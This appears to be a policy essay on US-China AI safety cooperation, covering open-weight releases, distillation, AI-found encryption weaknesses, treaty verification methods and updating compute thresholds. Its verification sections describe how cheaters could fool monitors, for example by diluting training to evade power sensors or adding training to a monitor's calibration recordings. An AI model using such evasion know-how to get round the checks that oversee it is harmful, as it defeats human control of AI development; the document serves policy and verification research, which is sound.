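Both governments have decided to accept the risks of open weights for now. A 2024 report under Biden recommended no restrictions on them, and Trump's AI Action Plan credits open models with "geostrategic value", since countries that build on American models will depend less on Chinese ones. MacCarthy and Schonander think China has a similar motive and wants its models embedded in the world's technology. They warn that Beijing would see American pressure on open weights as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies, and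 they advise leaving the subject out of the Dialogue.

China's policy may change without any pressure. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi called for openness in a July speech and for "security and controllability" in his next point. Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. That month officials were considering limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models, and Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, adds possible controls on weights, training data and chip designs. These measures seem designed at least partly to stop Americans from getting valuable models, though they might also keep dangerous ones from criminals.

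The delay between closed and open models gives defenders some time. CAISI estimated in the spring that Chinese models were eight months behind American ones. If that lag also applied to hacking, anyone could download the equivalent of April's Mythos by about December. It may take longer, because the gap in hacking was wider than the average. Bessent told CNBC in November that America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already in use in cyberattacks (interview in AsiaOne). Even with that lead, hospitals are vulnerable if their staff have not installed security updates.

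Several measures short of a ban would help. A developer can test a model as a criminal would use it, with the safeguards removed. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and tested it. A developer can also offer a model only on its own servers for some months and watch how people misuse it before deciding whether to release the weights.

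A third measure is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, as China's Framework 2.0 recommends for weapons. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered out text about biological threats, and the resulting models resisted attempts to restore that knowledge by training them on 300 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). Filtering suits biology better than hacking, because a model that writes good software has learned much of what it needs to attack software.

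On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek adopted a policy that requires separate approvals for running a model online and for releasing its weights. DeepSeek will also compare each candidate model with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed models. The comparison is sensible because a release adds little danger if an equally capable model can already be downloaded. But if every developer may go slightly beyond the last release, the increases compound, and ten releases that each raise a dangerous ability by 5% raise it by 63% in total. A fixed limit, such as the red lines in Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI's framework, would prevent this. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's policy refers to those red-line categories.

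In the Dialogue, the two governments could agree that each will give the other two weeks' notice before a company in its country releases an open-weight model that crosses an agreed warning level. Neither would gain a veto, but both would have time to tell hospitals and banks which security patches to install first.

### Distillation

Distillation can transfer a dangerous ability from a closed American model to an open Chinese one without anyone hacking into the American developer's systems. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Companies commonly do this with their own models. The dispute is about distilling another company's model without permission, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid when the aim is to build a competitor.

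According to a Fudan University memo, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories in February 2026 of using fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Kratsios made a wider accusation in a White House memo in April, but did not accuse Beijing of endorsing the practice. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI said that distillation was the core of the strategy of DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

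China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that distillation was a neutral technique used by developers worldwide, including American ones, and that it would respond to any action against Chinese companies over distillation with countermeasures (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July, Chen and Li add, the ministry had said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had also pointed out the irony that Anthropic trained its own models on internet data without asking permission, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Despite the dispute, Bessent and He Lifeng still met for talks in New York less than two weeks after the advisory.

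Nobody has published a good measure of how much distillation helps. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The volume of text doesn't settle the question, because a small amount of good data can matter a great deal late in training. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, they totaled 16 billion, about 1/900 of the tokens DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. But DeepSeek showed in 2025 that about 800,000 examples could pass much of its R1 model's reasoning ability to smaller models.

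Parts of the advisory's timeline are also hard to follow. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies might be referring to later versions of R1 and V3. They also say Moonshot AI used Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was available for three days in June and again from 1 July, and American and British testers were already examining Kimi K3 in July. Moonshot could have used Fable 5 to refine a model in that time but hardly to build one. Chan testified to Congress in April that a shortage of computing power was holding back Chinese laboratories, and that distillation only partly relieves it.

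For AI security, it matters more whether a copy inherits a dangerous ability without the original's refusals. Blocking hacking and biology questions from unverified accounts reduces this risk, because it keeps the most dangerous answers from both distillers and criminals. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. But a Chinese laboratory testing an American model for safety also sends thousands of systematic questions, possibly through a reseller, so it could be mistaken for a distiller, and altered answers would spoil its results. If the two governments begin to exchange testing methods, they will need a way for approved testers to identify themselves.

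### Weak encryption and when to warn a rival

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before the announcement, in which they withheld their methods and did not name the algorithms. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to resist quantum computers.

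A mathematical weakness in encryption is harder to fix than a flaw in a program because companies have to replace the encryption throughout their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to do this over several years but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

The United States treated allies and rivals differently. It briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was real, according to the news site The Record. There is no public sign that it briefed China. Chinese readers learned of the danger from the NSA's public warning of 2 December, which Xinhua's *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解* (2026) reported the next day. They therefore had the general advice almost as soon as Americans did. A private message would have to contain something more:

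| Information | Use to Chinese defenders | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to change to newer encryption | They can start work | Almost none |
| Names of the weak algorithms | They can replace the most exposed systems first | Shows where to search |
| Cost of an attack | They can judge which secrets are at risk | Shows whether the search is worthwhile |
| The method | They can check the claim themselves | A working attack |

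Keeping the algorithms secret will delay their rediscovery, but probably not for long. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, and Anthropic and OpenAI point out that "American labs are not the only research labs". If someone else has a 5% chance of finding them each month, the chance over a year is 46%. Leaks have also narrowed the search a little, since the Financial Times has reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common standard in online finance.

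One reason to tell China early which encryption systems are vulnerable is that its banks trade with American ones, and a criminal who broke the encryption could attack both. But Chinese intelligence could then direct its mathematicians and AI models at those systems while American hospitals were still using them. The NSA also has a less public reason to wait, since it might read Chinese messages in the meantime, and Beijing will assume that it is doing so.

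A reasonable compromise is for Washington to tell Beijing the names after the most critical American systems have been repaired but some weeks before it tells the public, so that Chinese operators can start repairs before criminals learn the names. Washington could ask for the same treatment in return, because a Chinese laboratory may make the next discovery of this kind.

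## Checking that the other side keeps its word

Each side can largely check the warnings and test methods it receives from the other. If Washington warned Beijing that an American AI agent had got into a hospital network in Chengdu, Chinese officials could soon check the message against the hospital's records. A Chinese laboratory that received an American test procedure could run it and see whether it worked. Most of what the Carnegie Endowment recommends for the Dialogue, such as limited sharing of information about new threats and ways to detect dangerous abilities, can be checked in this way. It is harder to check whether the other side is withholding information. A government that hears nothing about stolen models can't tell whether there were no thefts or the other side kept them quiet.

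Promises to hold back are harder still. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also under constraint. How much checking this takes depends on the promise:

| Commitment | What the other side would have to find out | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Warn of an AI incident | Whether the facts match its own records | Low |
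| Give notice before releasing an open-weight model | Whether a model appeared without notice | Low |
| Share test results for an unreleased model | Which model the testers used, and how | Moderate |
| Hold back any model that scores above a threshold | Whether such a model exists, and its score | High |
| Keep training runs below a certain size | What nearly all large groups of AI chips are doing | Very high |
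| Keep humans in control of military decisions | What happens inside command systems | No good method known |

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, propose limiting the size of AI training runs. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the limit. Verification is central to the plan because the members would not trust each other.

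### Four things to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the most detailed account of how such checks could work. They consider only large-scale AI, which they define as work that keeps thousands of specialised AI chips busy for several months. Each government would declare its large data centres and what it does with them, and the other would then try to answer four questions:

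| Question | Main ways to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the declared computation happen as described? | Re-running parts of it; records kept by the chips |
| Does the resulting model obey the rule? | Tests on computers that both sides trust |
| Are the declared data centres doing anything else? | Power sensors; taps on network cables |
| Are there data centres that nobody declared? | Chip tracking; intelligence; reports from staff |

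A side that wants to cheat needs to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a violation at a declared site but a 20% chance of finding a hidden one, a careful cheat would build a hidden site, and the system as a whole would have about a 20% chance of catching it.

Baker and colleagues conclude that governments could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification. Three use hardware, and the others rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They expect cheaters to get around the hardware until researchers have made much more progress.

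### Satellites and intelligence

An analyst can tell from satellite images of new buildings, power lines and cooling equipment that a large data centre exists, but not what its chips are computing. Larger data centres are much easier to detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022) at about 130 megawatts, which is hard to conceal from someone studying the electricity grid.

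*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) considers satellites a reliable way to find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Below that size, a data centre looks more like an ordinary building. The paper also cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which used public sources to locate sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. That is a low estimate of what a government could find, because Epoch looked only for the largest sites and intelligence agencies also have better images, spies and intercepted messages.

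The obvious way to hide a data center is to build it underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a less obvious option, a training run on 100,000 H100s on the seabed. It finds that power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would not. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour, and nobody can replace a cable inside a sealed capsule without raising the capsule.

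Heat from a working underwater capsule would probably go undetected except in shallow, calm water. Satellites would have a better chance of spotting the project during construction, when shipyards make the pressure vessels and one of the world's 60 or so cable-laying ships connects them to the shore. Teague and colleagues think a cheater would more likely choose an underground or disguised site on land. Their point about construction probably applies there too, since digging and deliveries are harder to hide than a finished building.

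Each government can already use intelligence gathering to check on the other, without the other's permission. Its weakness is that proving a violation may expose the source. An American official who accused China of running a secret data centre, for example, might have to reveal a spy or an intercepted call.

### Declarations of chips and data centres

Under a declaration system, each government would list its large data centres and the chips in them. The other would compare the list with records of factory output, sales and shipments to see whether many chips were missing from it. Inspectors could also follow a random sample of chips from the factory to the scrapyard.

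Tracking newly made AI chips is plausible because so few companies control key steps in their production. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could do this tracking with today's methods. However, outsiders could not count the output of China's own chip factories unless Beijing let them in. American export rules also give some Chinese buyers a reason to hide the chips they own.

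Chips already in use are the bigger problem. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. Of the rest, hundreds of thousands and possibly millions have no known owner. Even a 98% complete count would miss about 400,000 chips, enough for four clusters of 100,000. A side that cheated could hide more by reporting working chips as scrap or buying through front companies.

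The technology for a register is simple, but the two governments would have to agree to publish, or at least exchange, a list that both now treat as sensitive.

### On-site inspection and random samples

Inspectors at a data centre can count chips, read serial numbers and compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms. They can then conclude that the site holds the declared equipment and no more. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews the methods of the UN's nuclear inspectors as possible models. Inspectors could use cameras and tamper-evident seals to monitor the site between visits.

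Both countries already accept international inspectors at chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members may also demand a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, but none did in the convention's first 25 years, which shows that a right to inspect on suspicion may go unused.

Inspectors can't check every chip, but random sampling makes that unnecessary. Suppose a country declares a million chips and 1% of them break the rules. Inspectors pick 300 at random. The chance that all 300 are compliant is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of finding at least one violation is

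1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The result would be almost the same for ten million chips, because it depends on the share of chips that break the rules and hardly at all on the total.

The figure falls sharply if the country leaves whole sites out of its declaration. In the next table, a country has a million chips, 10,000 of which break the rules, and moves some of those 10,000 to undeclared sites. Inspectors still check 300 declared chips.

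| Share of rule-breaking chips at undeclared sites | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Half | 78% |
| 90% | 26% |
| 99% | 3% |
| All | 0% |

A sample of 3,000 would bring the 90% row back up to about 95%. The last row would stay the same no matter how many declared chips were sampled.

Sampling can also fail at declared sites, because chips that train a model together are usually at the same site. Suppose a country has 100 sites of equal size, and all the chips it uses to break the rules are at one of them. Inspectors who check 100 chips at each of three randomly chosen sites have also checked 300 chips, but they have only a 3% chance of visiting the site with the violation.

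The example also assumes that inspectors can recognise a violation. A chip used last night to train a forbidden model looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. The operator could also stop the forbidden work before the visit. Inspectors have mature methods for counting equipment, but they need records or instruments to find out what it was used for.

### Devices inside chips

An AI chip could keep the records itself, which would give a more direct view of the computation than any other method. Many existing chips have secure boot, which is meant to let a chip start only with approved software. That software could make the chip log each job and sign the log with a secret key. The other government could then check which code and data produced a given model.

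It is also the hardest to trust, because the country under inspection has the chips and can attack them for as long as it likes. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such protections. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in Intel and AMD security features. Some flaws are part of the chip and cannot be repaired, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

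Beijing would have another objection, since American companies design many of the best chips. In July 2025 China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in a chip it sold in China. Nvidia denied building any. A treaty would depend on tools like on-chip meters for computing work and remote off-switches, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists both among the tools that still need research.

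### Devices beside chips

Separate instruments avoid some of these problems, because engineers can add them to existing chips and both governments can examine them. Network taps copy some of the data that passes between chips or servers, so that a verifier can compare it with what the declared work should produce. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway device that would record a cluster's traffic for later checks, but so far the device is only a schematic design. An operator can defeat a tap by encrypting the data and withholding the key. Taps also can't read the fastest links between chips unless manufacturers redesign the hardware around those links.

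Power sensors have produced the best experimental results. Training a model and answering questions load a chip differently, which changes the current it draws. Two teams used labelled examples to teach software to recognise training. Gargiulo and Kulp, in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), reached 97% accuracy on families of models the software had not seen, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% across nine types of chip. But when an operator diluted a light form of training with other work, detection fell to 43% in one study and to between 48% and 88% in the other. A second test by Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection to at least 98%.

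In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and taught a monitor to recognize only the declared work, which was answering queries and sitting idle. The monitor raised an alarm at anything else. Kimpson then hid 188 bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among the declared work. The monitor caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Such speed would be valuable because a cheater gains more the longer the cheating goes unnoticed.

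The monitor learns from a recording of permitted work, which is the weak point because the operator controls the chip while the verifier makes the recording. In one of Kimpson's tests, the verifier used about 28 minutes of recordings to set the alarm level. Adding 90 seconds of training to those recordings made the monitor completely miss one kind of hidden training. The monitor raised no extra false alarms and still caught ordinary training, so a verifier who tested it only with ordinary training would have concluded that it worked. Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the recordings and also test the monitor with disguised training.

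The experiment used one chip and a model thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, and it did not include the diluted training that had caused problems in the earlier studies. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 chips would also produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. A large training run should set off alarms on many chips together, so verifiers could ignore isolated alarms, but nobody has shown that this works in a real data centre.

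### Re-running the declared work

A government might declare a harmless training run and carry out a different one. To help a verifier detect this, developers could save copies of the model at regular intervals during training, along with the data and code. The verifier would pick some of the intervals at random, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next on trusted computers, and check whether the results matched the saved copies.

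If a developer splits a run into 30,000 intervals and fakes 1% of them, re-running 300 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding a fake and takes 1% of the computation of the original run.

Chips round numbers slightly differently, so a repeated calculation rarely gives an identical result. The verifier has to accept small differences, which a cheat may be able to exploit. Researchers have also found ways to construct false training records that pass simple checks.

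An honest record also doesn't show what else the chips did. Suppose a developer declares that a training run took 100 days at 30% of the chips' full speed, when it took 75 days at 40%. Re-running the training would confirm that it produced the declared model, but wouldn't reveal the 25 days the developer had for secret work. Catching this requires power sensors or good estimates of how fast the run should have gone.

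Engineers are now building the first pilots. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes a system that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200s. The startup Lucid Computing is running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the safeguards and publishes its findings, including failures. Amodo reports no results from either project and has a commercial interest in the field.

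In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says the world lacks such tools.

### Protected reporting by staff

Staff may notice a violation that instruments miss, such as an order to switch off a sensor or install chips in an unlisted building. Under the programmes that Baker and colleagues describe, employees could see parts of their employer's declarations, meet verifiers regularly in person and receive rewards for reporting a violation. With regular meetings, employees would not have to attract attention by asking for one. Verifiers could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies.

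Large projects are exposed to leaks. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 95%. A government could respond by choosing 20 loyal people, which cuts the chance to 18%. It could also frighten everyone at once, in which case the chances would not be independent and 95% would be far too high. As AI takes over more research, secret projects will need fewer people.

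This method could start sooner than the other cooperative methods because it needs no new technology, but it would need new laws. Both countries punish people who give state secrets to foreigners, so each would have to make a narrow exception and persuade its own citizens that the exception was real. Trusting that exception would be a lot to ask of a Chinese engineer, or of an American engineer with a security clearance.

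### The conflict between inspection and secrecy

An inspector who can confirm that a training run followed the rules may also learn how to copy it. The code and data used to prove compliance are also a company's most valuable secrets, and the weights are its product. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal as showing that a country is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. Giving inspectors less information protects those secrets but makes it easier to cheat.

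Even a list of data centres would help an enemy choose targets, although the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear missiles were. Monitoring devices could contain hidden transmitters, or switches that shut down a data centre.

Neither government would let the other's inspectors into a data centre used for intelligence or weapons design, so both would ask for exemptions. A random sample of chips would miss exempt sites, just as it would miss undeclared ones. If 5% of a country's chips were exempt, it could do all its forbidden work on those chips, and inspectors could check every other chip without finding anything.

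The main proposal for protecting commercial secrets is sealed equipment that both sides have examined. For American sensors in a Chinese data centre, it might work like this:

1. Engineers from both countries agree on a simple, published design.
2. They watch the manufacture of a batch of 20 devices.
3. The Chinese side picks ten at random and takes them apart to look for anything extra.
4. Both sides seal the other ten and install them without an internet connection.
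5. The American side later inspects some of the seals for tampering.

If five of the 20 devices contained a hidden transmitter, the Chinese side would have a 98% chance of taking apart at least one of those five. If only one did, the chance would be 50%, and a single bugged device might be enough for a spy. The engineers would also have to recognise the transmitter, which is difficult with modern chips.

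More sensitive checks could take place in what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. For a Chinese model, the United States would supply and guard the computers, while China would control the building around them and everything that left it. The Chinese developer would load its model, the computers would run the agreed tests, and only a short result would come out. A trillion-parameter model contains about eight trillion bits and 1,000 pass-or-fail results contain only 1,000, so nobody could smuggle the model out through the results. A few well-chosen tests could still reveal something valuable about the model, so the developer would want some control over which tests were run.

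Some of the technology for checking compliance already exists. Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have run a pilot in which security features in the chips kept both the model and the test questions private. But the participants were already on good terms, and a hostile government would try much harder to break the protection.

Joint development could make the equipment easier to trust. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. Two years later both governments ratified a treaty, signed in 1974, that limited the size of such tests. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories worked together in the 1990s on ways to guard and account for nuclear material, and held a joint demonstration in Beijing in 1998, but the work stopped after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of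 stealing American warhead designs.

There is at least some shared interest in trying again. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes American and Chinese scholars, discusses how the two countries could research verification in a way both would trust. It describes the available methods as varying in maturity and needing more testing. The two governments could start with a power sensor and an old chip running a public model, which would expose very little.

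### What verification cannot reach

All these methods work best on projects that need many chips. The smallest site that satellites can reliably find has about 10,000 H100s. Based on common outside estimates of the computing power used to train the original GPT-4, a site that size could train a model on the same scale in roughly two months. Today's frontier models need far more computing power, but the amount needed for a given ability keeps falling. A developer could also split a training run across several small sites, although slow connections between them would make it less efficient.

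Some dangerous work, such as stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model, takes far less computing power than training the model did. A small group can also run a model that took thousands of chips to train. Monitoring that could catch this would have to cover universities, small companies and perhaps home computers, and neither government is likely to accept such monitoring from the other.

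Verification also comes too late once someone has copied a model. A government could show inspectors an empty server and a record of the deletion, but it could not prove that no other copy existed. The same is true of a new training method once researchers have learned it. An agreement to destroy a dangerous model would therefore depend on trust, or on securing the model against copying before it left its first data centre.

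## Revising the rules as models improve

A rule written for one year's AI would not stay useful for long, even with perfect inspection. Bessent told a New York audience in November that advances in AI would require work on "new areas of risk management", according to The Straits Times. Neither government has publicly proposed a way to update whatever the Dialogue produces.

### How a computing threshold loses its force

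Many proposed limits are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A California law of 2025 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 poses a systemic risk. This measure is convenient because developers can calculate it before training and it depends on chips, which inspectors can count.

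Imagine that the two governments agree to test every model above 10^26 operations. As algorithms and training data improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability. If the number halves every h months, then after t months it is

10^26 × 2^(−t/h)

If the training compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, it falls to an eighth in two years, from 10^26 operations to 1.25 × 10^25. A developer could then build a model as capable as those the governments meant to test, without having to test it.

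*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated the eight-month halving time from more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023, with a range of about 5 to 14 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists two later halving times of 6 and 7.5 months, but these offer limited support for the estimate. The 6-month figure was a guess by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The 7.5-month figure, from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025), is for the computation needed to run a model, not to train it.

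The latest estimate of gains in training efficiency is much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measured how quickly the computation needed to match earlier models fell. The gain was 60-fold a year under one way of averaging the data and 16-fold under another. The essay forecast a gain of about 20-fold for the following year.

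| Estimate | Halving time | Operations needed after two years | Time on 10,000 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 14 months | 3 × 10^25 | 88 days |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 8 months | 1.25 × 10^25 | 36 days |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5 months | 3.6 × 10^24 | 10 days |
| MIRI, forecast | 2.8 months | 2.5 × 10^23 | 17 hours |
| MIRI, highest | 2 months | 2.8 × 10^22 | 2 hours |

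The last column assumes that the chips run at 40% of full speed. At that speed, the original 10^26 operations would take about 290 days. On MIRI's forecast, after two years a developer could do the same job with 500 chips in about two weeks. Such a project would be far too small for satellites to find, so the rule would become hard to check as well as easy to avoid.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objects that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of computation, so later models could easily match them with less. That is a good reason to doubt that the best methods improve 20-fold a year. But if officials base their threshold on an inefficiently trained model, it will already be too high when they sign the agreement.

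They could write the decline into the rule and halve the threshold every eight months. After five years the threshold would be about 5.5 × 10^23 and would cover many harmless models from small companies and universities. A falling threshold therefore keeps the rule useful for some years, but it can't track a particular danger indefinitely.

### Why capability thresholds age differently

A threshold might instead depend on what a model can do, such as completing a simulated attack on a company network without help. Cheaper training doesn't weaken this kind of rule, because the model has the same ability whatever its training cost, but the rule's weak point is the test used to measure that ability.

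As models improve, tests run out of questions that are hard for them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the length of task that AI can reliably complete had been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. If a test's longest task would take a person 32 hours and models can now manage one-hour tasks, they would reach the top of the test in 20 months at the faster rate, instead of 35. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

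A model's score can also change while the model stays the same. Better software around a model may let it pass a test in June that it failed in January, so one reassuring result is not enough. The same score can also come to indicate less danger. Once hospitals and banks have repaired the flaws that a 2026 model could exploit, that model is less of a threat, and officials might reasonably loosen the rule.

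A developer learns a model's abilities only after training it, when the model may already be at risk of theft. Thresholds based on computation and thresholds based on test results therefore work best together. The amount of computation a project uses can determine whether it needs testing, and the test results can determine what happens next. Officials would have to revise both thresholds as models improve.

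### Procedures for changing a rule

The simplest procedure is a scheduled review. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it falls by 65% between annual reviews and by about 40% between six-monthly ones. On MIRI's forecast, it falls by 95% and 78% respectively.

Reviews go faster when the numbers sit in a technical annex that officials can change without reopening the main agreement. The EU's AI Act works roughly like this, since the European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold without new legislation. The two governments could also agree that certain test results trigger a review. If any model from either country scored above 80% on an agreed test, for example, technical staff might have 30 days to propose a harder one.

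An expiry date forces governments to decide whether to renew or revise an agreement. The US-China agreement on science and technology, signed in 1979, ran for renewable terms of about five years. When the term ended in August 2023, the United States agreed only to short extensions, and the agreement lapsed a year later. In December 2024 the two governments renewed it with a narrower scope that left out critical and emerging technologies. The deadline made them modernise an old text, but it also left them with no agreement for more than three months. For AI, it would be safer to set expiry dates for thresholds than for meetings.

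The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has the best-known procedure of this kind. Scientific and technical panels report at least every four years. The members can then tighten the schedule for any chemical already on the list, by a two-thirds vote if they can't reach consensus. The change binds all members without ratification. The original text required developed countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. In London in 1990 the members replaced this with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

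The Standing Consultative Commission, the US-Soviet body for the 1972 treaty on missile defences, changed much less. By July 1974 it had produced detailed procedures for dismantling weapons. Early in 1975 American officials complained there that the Soviet Union was using an air-defence radar during missile-defence tests. The activity soon stopped, but the commission took until November 1978 to agree on what testing "in an ABM [anti-ballistic missile] mode" meant.

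| Change | What the period covers | Length | Fall in computation needed over that time, at an 8-month halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster CFC phase-out, London 1990 | Adoption to legal effect | 8 months | 2-fold |
| New chemicals, London 1990 | Adoption to legal effect | 25 months | 9-fold |
| Dismantling procedures, 1974 | Creation of the commission to agreement | 18 months | 5-fold |
| Definition of a missile-defence test, 1978 | Complaint to agreement | About 45 months | About 50-fold |

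The commission was slowest when working on definitions, and AI rules will need many of them. It also struggled with very important questions. The United States discovered a forbidden Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and Moscow admitted the violation only in 1989. Talks on which newer missile defences the treaty allowed began in 1993 and produced a text in 1997, but the text never took effect, partly because the US Senate insisted on approving it. Putting rules in an annex saves time only as long as legislators accept that the rules are technical.

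The Montreal Protocol had advantages that an AI agreement would lack. Chemical companies were developing substitutes for CFCs, and no country expected to gain global dominance by making more CFCs. Its voting rule also wouldn't work between two countries, since either could refuse any change. The United States and China could still follow the protocol in keeping the numbers separate from the main text and having experts review changes before a decision. For example, a joint technical group might propose a new threshold that took effect after 60 days unless either government objected. Each government would keep its veto but would have to use it openly, and could not block a revision by failing to answer.

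### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

These intervals may all be too long if AI is already speeding up AI development. Researchers call the full version of this process recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same, with little or no human help.

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company sorted about 15,000 tasks from its July work records into categories. Claude then examined how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the level of automation. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August. The February figure was under 1%. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from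 a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy. Because Claude did the grading, outsiders should treat the exact figure with caution, but the increase is too large to be mostly a grading error.

METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks, using internal data and staff interviews, and published its findings in November. It estimated that the company's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on a combined test score since October 2025, up from about 15. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) gives the ratio as 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. A summary of the findings in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) lists no observed bottleneck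 that would prevent further acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

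The 26% figure can't account for the whole speed-up. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. This treats a share of tasks as a share of time, which is only roughly right. Any further gain must come from work that people and Claude do together, or from better ideas. Human steps become bottlenecks because they take as long as before while other steps speed up. At Anthropic, checking code had already become a bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

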